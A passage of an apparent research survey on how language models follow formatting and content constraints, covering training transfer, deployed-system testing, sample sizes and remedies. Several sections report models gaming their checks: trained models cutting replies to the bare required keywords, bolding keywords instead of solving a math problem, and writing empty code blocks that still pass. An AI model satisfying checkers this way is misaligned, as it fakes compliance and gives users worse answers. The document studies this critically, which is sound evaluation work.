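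The researchers trained six models of up to 14 billion parameters on 7,906 of these prompts, rewarding each reply for the number of constraints it met. Scores also rose on IFEval and on Multi-IF, a benchmark of conversations in several languages, although all the training prompts were single requests. Scores for knowledge, mathematics and coding stayed about the same. But the training constraints were much like IFEval's, covering keywords, punctuation, format and length, so the result is better evidence of transfer to new prompts and conversations than to new kinds of rules.

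They also compared the models' parameters before and after training. The largest relative changes were in the attention modules, the parts of the network that let one token draw on others. These changes were spread fairly evenly over the layers. In one example, the phrase "5 words" gained influence over Llama's reply. The researchers think the models became better at detecting constraints.

That is a plausible candidate for a common component, because a model has to notice every rule before it can follow it. Counting the words would still be a separate skill. But the size of a parameter change doesn't show how much it matters. A direct test would be to restore the old attention parameters and check whether the gains disappear.

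### Content rules and rules for one section

*LIFT* tests transfer to a different kind of task. Its prompts ask for a document with a given outline and attach constraints to individual sections. One section might have to be in German, use the word "tournament" at least three times, and cover the history of the event. A model judge checks the coverage. Each rule is checked only against the section it applies to. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on either these prompts (LIFT-Train) or IFTrain. The table shows the change on each benchmark in percentage points.

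| Benchmark | After IFTrain | After LIFT-Train |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | +5.2 | +1.1 |
| IFBench | +16.0 | +0.8 |
| LIFT's own benchmark | +2.8 | +39.9 |
| AdvancedIF | −1.8 | +0.9 |
| ComplexBench | −0.8 | +0.3 |

Each training set greatly improves scores on the benchmark it resembles and barely improves them on the other. If both trained the same ability, a 40-point gain on one benchmark should have raised the IFBench score by more than a point.

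Neither training set imitates the benchmarks in the last two rows. The paper presents the results on these benchmarks as evidence that LIFT-Train generalizes while IFTrain does harm. But AdvancedIF has 1,645 conversations and ComplexBench has 1,150 prompts, so each score has a standard error of a little over one point, and most of these changes could be chance.

IFTrain did clearly damage the replies in another way. Its reward ignores whether a reply answers the question, and the median reply shrank from 114 words to 28.5 by step 180 and 18 by step 390. Some replies were little more than the required words. With LIFT-Train, which also rewards content, the median stayed above 380 words. IFTrain may therefore have produced some real transfer even though it didn't help on AdvancedIF, since a model could get better at following rules while getting worse at everything else the benchmark scores.

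Pyatkin and colleagues had seen the same problem. One trained model answered a math question by repeating the required keywords in bold. They added a bonus for replies that a separate reward model rated highly and a penalty for the rest. This raised the score on AlpacaEval, a test of general answer quality, from 21.3 to 31.6, but the IFBench score fell from 44.6% to 30%, not far above where the model started. The model trained this way may also have trained for a different number of steps, so the bonus and penalty may not account for the whole drop.

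Within *LIFT*, training transfers much better between rules for one section and rules for the whole response. Qwen3-32B scored 0.60 on whole-response prompts before training, 0.81 after training only on prompts with section rules, and 0.90 after training on both kinds. Training on section rules alone therefore produced about 70% of the gain from training on both. When the model trained only on whole-response rules and was tested on section rules, the figure was about 47%. This kind of transfer is easier than transfer from keywords to content because both kinds of prompt shared the same constraint types and the same judge.

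Frontier models also rank differently on the two kinds of rules. GPT-5.5 comes first of nine on section rules, at 0.96, but fifth on whole-response rules, at 0.71. The much weaker GPT-5 nano scores 0.59 on section rules and also 0.71 on whole-response rules. Some of the low whole-response scores may come from impossible prompts, because the procedure that writes the prompts doesn't check whether their constraints conflict.

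### One component or many

Other training sets transfer further. Mehta and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on prompts with criteria written by experts. The model gained 15.5 points on new prompts of the same kind, 8.4 on AdvancedIF and 10.1 on MultiChallenge, a test of long conversations. The largest gain, 22 points, was in following instructions given earlier in a conversation. The training data included neither benchmark, and different people wrote the criteria for AdvancedIF. The researchers do not establish why the training transfers.

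*Instructions are all you need* (2025) derives its rewards from the instructions themselves, without outside labels. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way gained 6.1 points on AgentIF and 7.3 on MultiChallenge, both of which contain constraints unlike those it was trained on.

The size of the transfer therefore depends on how similar the rules are. Dividing the gain on the less familiar test by the gain on the familiar one gives a rough comparison:

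| Training | Tested on | Share of the familiar gain |
|---|---|---|
| LIFT-Train | IFBench | 2% |
| Expert criteria | AdvancedIF | 54% |
| Expert criteria | MultiChallenge | 65% |

These shares are approximate, because a point may be harder to gain on one benchmark than on another. Still, a single ability should produce substantial transfer everywhere, and fully separate skills should produce almost none. The range of transfer fits a mix of a common component and specific skills better than either extreme. The evidence from activations also fits this mix better, since most signals belong to one constraint but a few work for several.

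Similar rules might also share skills even if no single component is common to all rules, as in the "sampling" account of intelligence. For example, counting helps with both word limits and sentence limits, but not with tone. The weak transfer between IFTrain and LIFT-Train fits this account well. The gains on MultiChallenge are harder to explain this way, because remembering an earlier request is useful whatever the request was.

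If there is a common component, it doesn't seem to be general capability. In Pyatkin and colleagues' main experiment, Tülu's scores on knowledge and mathematics fell by one to two points while its compliance rose. *Instructions are all you need* also reports declines on some general benchmarks and describes instruction-following and reasoning as distinct capabilities.

None of these studies trains a model on only one of the five kinds of constraint and then reports compliance on the other four. That experiment would measure the common component much more directly, as long as training also rewarded the content of the replies. Without that reward, the model might just learn to write 18-word answers.

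## Testing and enforcing constraints in deployed systems

In November 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that ChatGPT would now avoid em dashes if users banned them in their custom instructions, the standing preferences that apply to all their chats. He posted that ChatGPT "finally does what it's supposed to do", according to Storyboard18's *Sam Altman celebrates 'no em-dash' update, sparks online debate among ChatGPT Users* (2025). Engadget's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will listen* reports that the chatbot had previously used em dashes even when told not to.

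The company's own statement, quoted in heise online's *Sam Altman*, more cautiously describes ChatGPT as "better at not using em dashes" when custom instructions forbid them. Neither statement gives a compliance rate, so users couldn't tell whether the ban now worked 90% of the time or 99.9%.

OpenAI had released a new version of the model, GPT-5.1, a few days earlier. In *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all*, published at the launch, OpenAI executive Fidji Simo acknowledged that custom instructions hadn't always worked and gave em dashes as an example.

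This was hard to predict from the model's published scores. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) reports 99.0% on COLLIE, a test of writing text under constraints, and GPT-5 scores 95% to 96% on IFEval. But IFEval has no rule about em dashes, so a model could use them in every reply without lowering its score. OpenAI's scores also come from GPT-5 with a high level of reasoning, while ChatGPT answered some requests with a separate model that doesn't reason first.

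OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1* (2025) documents another failure. A user tells GPT-5 to always respond with six words, and the model agrees in six words. When the user asks where to travel, it suggests Japan in six words but then adds four more sentences. Its next reply has six words again. A test that checked only the first reply would have missed it.

### Scores on developers' own instructions

OpenAI also has an internal test that is closer to production than IFEval because it is based on developers' use cases and feedback. It covers custom formats, things to avoid, steps in a set order, required content, sorting, and admitting when the answer isn't available. The table combines scores from the GPT-5 announcement and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API*.

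| Model | IFEval | COLLIE | Hard prompts from developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.0% | 50.2% | 29.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 87.4% | 65.8% | 49.1% |
| GPT-4.5 | 88.2% | 72.3% | 54.0% |
| o3-mini | 93.9% | 98.7% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5 | – | 99.0% | 64.0% |

OpenAI reports scores for only the hardest prompts, so the low scores in the last column don't mean that GPT-4o fails 70% of ordinary requests. The order of the models is more useful than the scores themselves. o3-mini leads GPT-4.5 by 26 points on COLLIE but trails it by 4 on the developers' prompts. A company choosing between them on COLLIE scores alone could easily have picked the worse one for its product. OpenAI doesn't publish separate scores for the six kinds of instruction, so the company couldn't have checked how the models did on the kind it needed.

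Deccan AI's *IF Benchmark* evaluates GPT-5.2 with high reasoning and Gemini 3 Pro separately on different kinds of constraint. Deccan AI is a commercial evaluator, so it has an interest in showing that standard benchmarks miss important failures. Its experts wrote 278 prompts, and three annotators scored each response.

| Failure rate | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Tables | 42.6% | 10.6% |
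| Structured data | 17.6% | 7.8% |
| Number of sentences | 40% | 28% |
| Number of words, within 5% | 18.8% | 27.4% |
| Forbidden words | 14.6% | 25% |
| Required words | 12.5% | 10.5% |

GPT-5.2 fully followed the constraints in 70.9% of its responses and Gemini in 59.4%, but Gemini was much better at tables. The percentages for tables are consistent with 20 failures for GPT-5.2 and 5 for Gemini, in 47 attempts each. Even with so few attempts, the 95% intervals for the failure rates don't overlap (about 30% to 57% for GPT-5.2 and 5% to 23% for Gemini). The smaller gaps in the results table could be due to chance.

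Deccan AI also wrote prompts with contradictory requirements, where the best response is to point out the conflict. GPT-5.2 succeeded on 70.5% of these and Gemini on 44.8%. For prompts whose requirements are in tension but compatible, Deccan AI reports Gemini's success rate as both 78.6% and 67.3%, so it's unclear how much the contradictions lowered Gemini's score.

### A test procedure

Since none of these benchmarks contains the bank's own rules, the bank has to test them itself:

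1. **List the constraints.** The list should include rules that other software or the law imposes, even if nobody put them in the prompt. For each rule, the bank should decide what failure rate it can accept. It might tolerate a few emails with the wrong bullets but none that promise "guaranteed" returns.
2. **Write a checker for each one.** The checker should examine the text that reaches the customer or the next program. The bank should try it on responses that follow the rule and on responses edited to break it, and then read some of the responses that pass.
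3. **Measure default compliance.** The same checker should score responses to the same prompts with the constraint removed.
4. **Vary the wording.** A few natural versions of each rule are enough to show whether its rate depends on the phrasing.
5. **Test at the real constraint load.** The prompts should contain all the rules that the live system uses, with the same model, settings and output limit. If customers can reply, the test should include later turns of the conversation.
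6. **Report every rate.** Each constraint needs its own compliance rate and confidence interval, alongside the share of responses that satisfy all the constraints together.
7. **Compare the answers.** People or a model judge should see responses written with and without the constraints side by side, to check that following the rules hasn't made the content worse.

Responses that pass a check are worth reading because models can satisfy the checker without doing what the user wanted. One rule in the Constraint Saturation Evaluation requires blocks of code. Vasileva found that 82% of the passing responses contained empty blocks, including all of GPT-5.5's.

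The choice of model judge also affects scores. On MultiChallenge, GPT-4o's score rose from 27.8% to 39.9% when OpenAI replaced the default judge with o3-mini, which it had found to be more accurate.

Vasileva estimates that deployed systems usually combine two to six constraints, plus unwritten expectations. The bank has five, so it doesn't need to test twelve at once, but testing one at a time would probably overstate how well the live system will do.

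### How many responses to test

The number of responses needed to estimate a compliance rate r to within a margin E, with 95% confidence, is about

n = 1.96² × r × (1 − r) / E²

The required sample size, n, is largest when the true compliance rate, r, is 50%. For a margin of 5 percentage points at 95% confidence, n = 3.8416 × 0.25 / 0.0025 = 384.2, so 385 responses are enough whatever the true rate is. If every prompt contains all five constraints, the same 385 responses can be used to estimate all five compliance rates.

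The table shows what the bank's report might look like. The numbers are invented.

| Constraint | Without the rule | With the rule | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSON | 0% | 99.0% | 97.4% to 99.6% |
| Only dashes for lists | 31% | 83.1% | 79.1% to 86.5% |
| Both keywords | 12% | 94.0% | 91.2% to 96.0% |
| Flesch score of 70 to 80 | 22% | 54.0% | 49.0% to 58.9% |
| Formal tone | 96% | 97.9% | 96.0% to 98.9% |
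| **All five** | **0%** | **42.9%** | **38.0% to 47.8%** |

The five rates average 86%, but fewer than half of the emails could go out unchanged. Most of the failures come from the Flesch target, which the bank may not need. The instruction about tone has almost no measurable effect, so the bank could try removing it.

A margin of 5 points is too wide for rules that must almost never fail. If none of the 385 emails contained a forbidden word, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.8% (3/385). At that rate, a bank that sends 5,000 emails a day would send about 39 with a forbidden word. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 emails without a failure.

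The responses should also come from different prompts. Suppose the bank uses 77 prompts and generates five emails from each. That makes 385 emails, but emails from the same prompt tend to pass or fail together. If their verdicts have a correlation of 0.5, the sample is worth

385 / (1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5) ≈ 128 independent emails

and the margin grows from 5 points to almost 9.

Test results also apply only to the model that the bank tested, so when a provider releases a new version, the bank should run the same prompts on it before switching. Comparing two versions is less precise than measuring one. With 385 responses from each, the margin of error on the difference can reach 7 percentage points, though using the same prompts for both often narrows it.

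### Remedies for different constraints

The easiest remedy is often to correct the output with code instead of relying on the model. For example, if an email uses asterisks for its bullets, a few lines of code can turn them into dashes. Other rules need a different approach. No study compares all of the remedies below on the same constraints, so the table is partly based on judgement.

| Constraint | First remedy to try | What can still go wrong |
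|---|---|---|
| JSON | Constrained decoding | The values may be wrong |
| Only dashes for lists | Code that replaces other bullets | The code may change an asterisk that isn't a bullet |
| Required words | A search, then a request to add what is missing | The word may fit awkwardly |
| Forbidden words | A search, then a rewrite of the sentence | The new sentence may make the same claim in other words |
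| Length or readability | Software that measures the text and requests edits | The edits may remove facts |
| Tone | A model judge tested against people | The judge may accept failures |

Changing the requirement can also help. Deccan AI found that both models were better at writing a set number of items than a set number of words or sentences, so "three bullet points" may be a safer instruction than "60 words". OpenAI also changed a requirement for GPT-5. The model previously had to use JSON whenever it passed text to other software, and in long texts it sometimes made mistakes with quotation marks and line breaks. Developers can now let it send plain text, which left its score on a coding benchmark about the same.

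General remedies that give the model more time or more attempts have helped less than one might expect. Vasileva tested three of them on three models each, using prompts from the Constraint Saturation Evaluation. The main measure was the number of constraints at which a model's rate of full success fell below 50%.

**Planning.** The prompt told the model to write a plan before its answer, and a control group had the same token limit but no plan. The curves fitted to the results are

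compliance with a plan = 90.2% × 0.952^(k − 1)

compliance without a plan = 93.0% × 0.948^(k − 1)

where k is the number of constraints. At eight constraints, both give 64%. The effect on full success was also inconsistent, and the strongest model did slightly worse with a plan. One of the three models wrote the plan only 56% of the time, but the other two always did, so ignored instructions don't explain the result.

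In a test of self-correction, each model received its own answer and an instruction to check and revise it. The rate of full success rose by 11.5 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 3.7 for GPT-5.5, but didn't change for Claude 4.7 Opus. Weak models have more borderline answers to repair. The models had to find their own mistakes, whereas in Zhou and colleagues' readability loop, code measured the text and showed which way to change it. That may be why the loop worked so much better, although the two experiments differ in many other ways.

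**Five attempts.** The model answered each prompt five times, and the prompt counted as a success if any answer satisfied every constraint. If attempts were independent and each had a probability p of success, the chance of at least one success would be

1 − (1 − p)⁵

For p = 30%, that is 83%, a gain of 53 points. Under independence, the predicted maximum gains for the three models in this test were 51 to 54 points, but the actual gains were 22 to 24.

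Vasileva estimates that self-correction and retries each let a model satisfy one to two more constraints. Retries help less than the formula for independent attempts predicts because a model tends to fail the same prompts again. Its five answers to a prompt nearly all differed in wording, but often every one broke a rule. In an extreme case, a model that always succeeds on half of its prompts and always fails on the rest would pass 50% with one attempt and still 50% with five, while the formula would predict 97%.

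Retries also require a checker that can pick out the successful answer. Suppose 80% of emails have the right tone, and a judge accepts all of those and half of the others. If the bank retries until the judge accepts an email, 11% of the emails it sends will have the wrong tone even if the attempts are independent, and the judge will have accepted every one of them.

### Correct answers that become wrong

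Improving compliance can make the answer worse. Qi and colleagues measured this in January 2026 by adding "self-evident" constraints to problems that a model had already solved. The model's own correct answer already met these constraints. Each problem got five, covering the earlier answer's length, style, structure and method, and a word that it used or avoided. SustainScore is the share of these problems that the model still solves with the constraints added.

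The problems covered mathematics, programming, and questions that require combining several facts. The table shows SustainScores for five of the 21 models, all of which score at least 90% on IFEval.

| Model | IFEval | Mathematics | Questions | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.5% | 96.7% | 85.0% | 92.6% |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct | 94.0% | 97.8% | 83.2% | 84.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92.9% | 84.5% | 73.0% | 86.6% |
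| GPT-4.1 mini | 90.9% | 94.3% | 83.6% | 50.8% |
| GLM-Z1-32B | 90.5% | 89.9% | 66.5% | 38.2% |

GPT-4.1 mini failed almost half of the programming problems it had solved before, even though its earlier answers showed that it could satisfy the constraints.

Some of this loss isn't caused by the constraints. A model may solve a problem partly by luck, so any change to the prompt can turn some successes into failures. Qi and colleagues tested this on six models by rewording mathematics problems until they were as long as the versions with constraints. The models still solved 94.6% of the longer problems on average, against 89.4% of those with constraints. Rewording alone therefore accounts for about half of the total loss in this test, though the researchers call its effect negligible. They didn't run the same control for questions or programming, where the losses are often much larger.

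Qi and colleagues also read 50 of the failures. In some, the model reasoned incorrectly. In others, it found the right solution but left out a unit or used the wrong format, so automatic scoring marked it wrong. Such an answer might be fine for a person but unusable by a program.

When models were given only one added constraint at a time, length and keyword rules reduced correct answers the most. Models of up to 72 billion parameters kept 77% of their correct answers with either kind of rule, 82% with a style rule, 84% with a method rule and 85% with a structure rule. The differences were small in mathematics and largest in programming, where models kept 70% with a keyword rule and 87% with a structure rule. Requiring or banning a word in a program can affect how it works, so this result may not apply to emails.

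Telling models to put the correct solution first and the constraint second didn't solve the problem, because the average score in mathematics stayed almost the same, at 89.9%.

### Shorter answers after a small ban

*One Token Away from Collapse* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues, April 2026) tested rules similar to the em dash ban. Models answered 40 requests for explanations, advice and comparisons, with and without a ban on punctuation, common words or lists. A model judge saw both answers side by side and rated how comprehensive each was from 1 to 10. The bans lowered the average rating by 14% to 48%, depending on the model and the judge.

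| Ban | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Commas | −27% | −42% |
| Semicolons | −24% | −33% |
| The word "the" | −23% | −32% |
| Colons | −27% | −30% |
| "However", "therefore" and similar words | −19% | −27% |
| Bullet points, numbered lists and dashes | −13% | −15% |

The models tested usually obeyed bans on common tokens, but their answers became much shorter. GPT-4o mini's average answer fell from 472 words to 216. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues think training teaches models a few templates for good answers, which the models can't use when a common token is banned.

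That explanation doesn't easily account for the semicolon result. Most answers need few or no semicolons, yet banning them harmed answers about as much as banning "the". Perhaps any unusual restriction makes these models answer briefly, whether or not it affects the words they would have used.

The researchers also tested versions of the three open models from before instruction training. Those versions lost less, and one improved slightly. The difference was fairly small for Mistral 7B, which lost 11% before instruction training and 17% after it.

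When the model wrote freely and then was asked to rewrite its answers without the forbidden token, the answers regained much of their lost length. This test used ten requests and two bans, one on commas and one on "the".

| Model | Length kept when the ban is in the first prompt | Length kept after writing freely and rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49% | 96% |
| Mistral 7B | 52% | 91% |
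| Qwen2.5 7B | 13% | 59% |

These figures measure length, not comprehensiveness. The rewriting prompt also included an instruction to keep the answer comprehensive, which the original prompt lacked. Some of the gain may come from that instruction, and adding it to the original prompt is worth trying because it would take less compute than rewriting. Rewriting also isn't reliable for every model. Some of Qwen's attempts to remove commas produced four words or fewer.

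All four models are small and fairly old, and nobody has published a similar test of ChatGPT's em dash ban. A bank that bans a punctuation mark for brand reasons should check whether its emails have become less informative.

The result will depend on how the bank compares emails written with and without the bans. When the judge in this study scored Llama's answers one at a time, the bans lowered measured quality by 3.5%, against 23.4% when it compared both versions side by side. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues conclude that scoring answers separately misses most of the loss. But side-by-side comparison could also make the judge score short answers too low, and the study has no human ratings to show which method is more accurate. The bank could avoid this problem by listing the facts that every email needs, such as the interest rate and the minimum deposit, and counting how many appear in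 each version.
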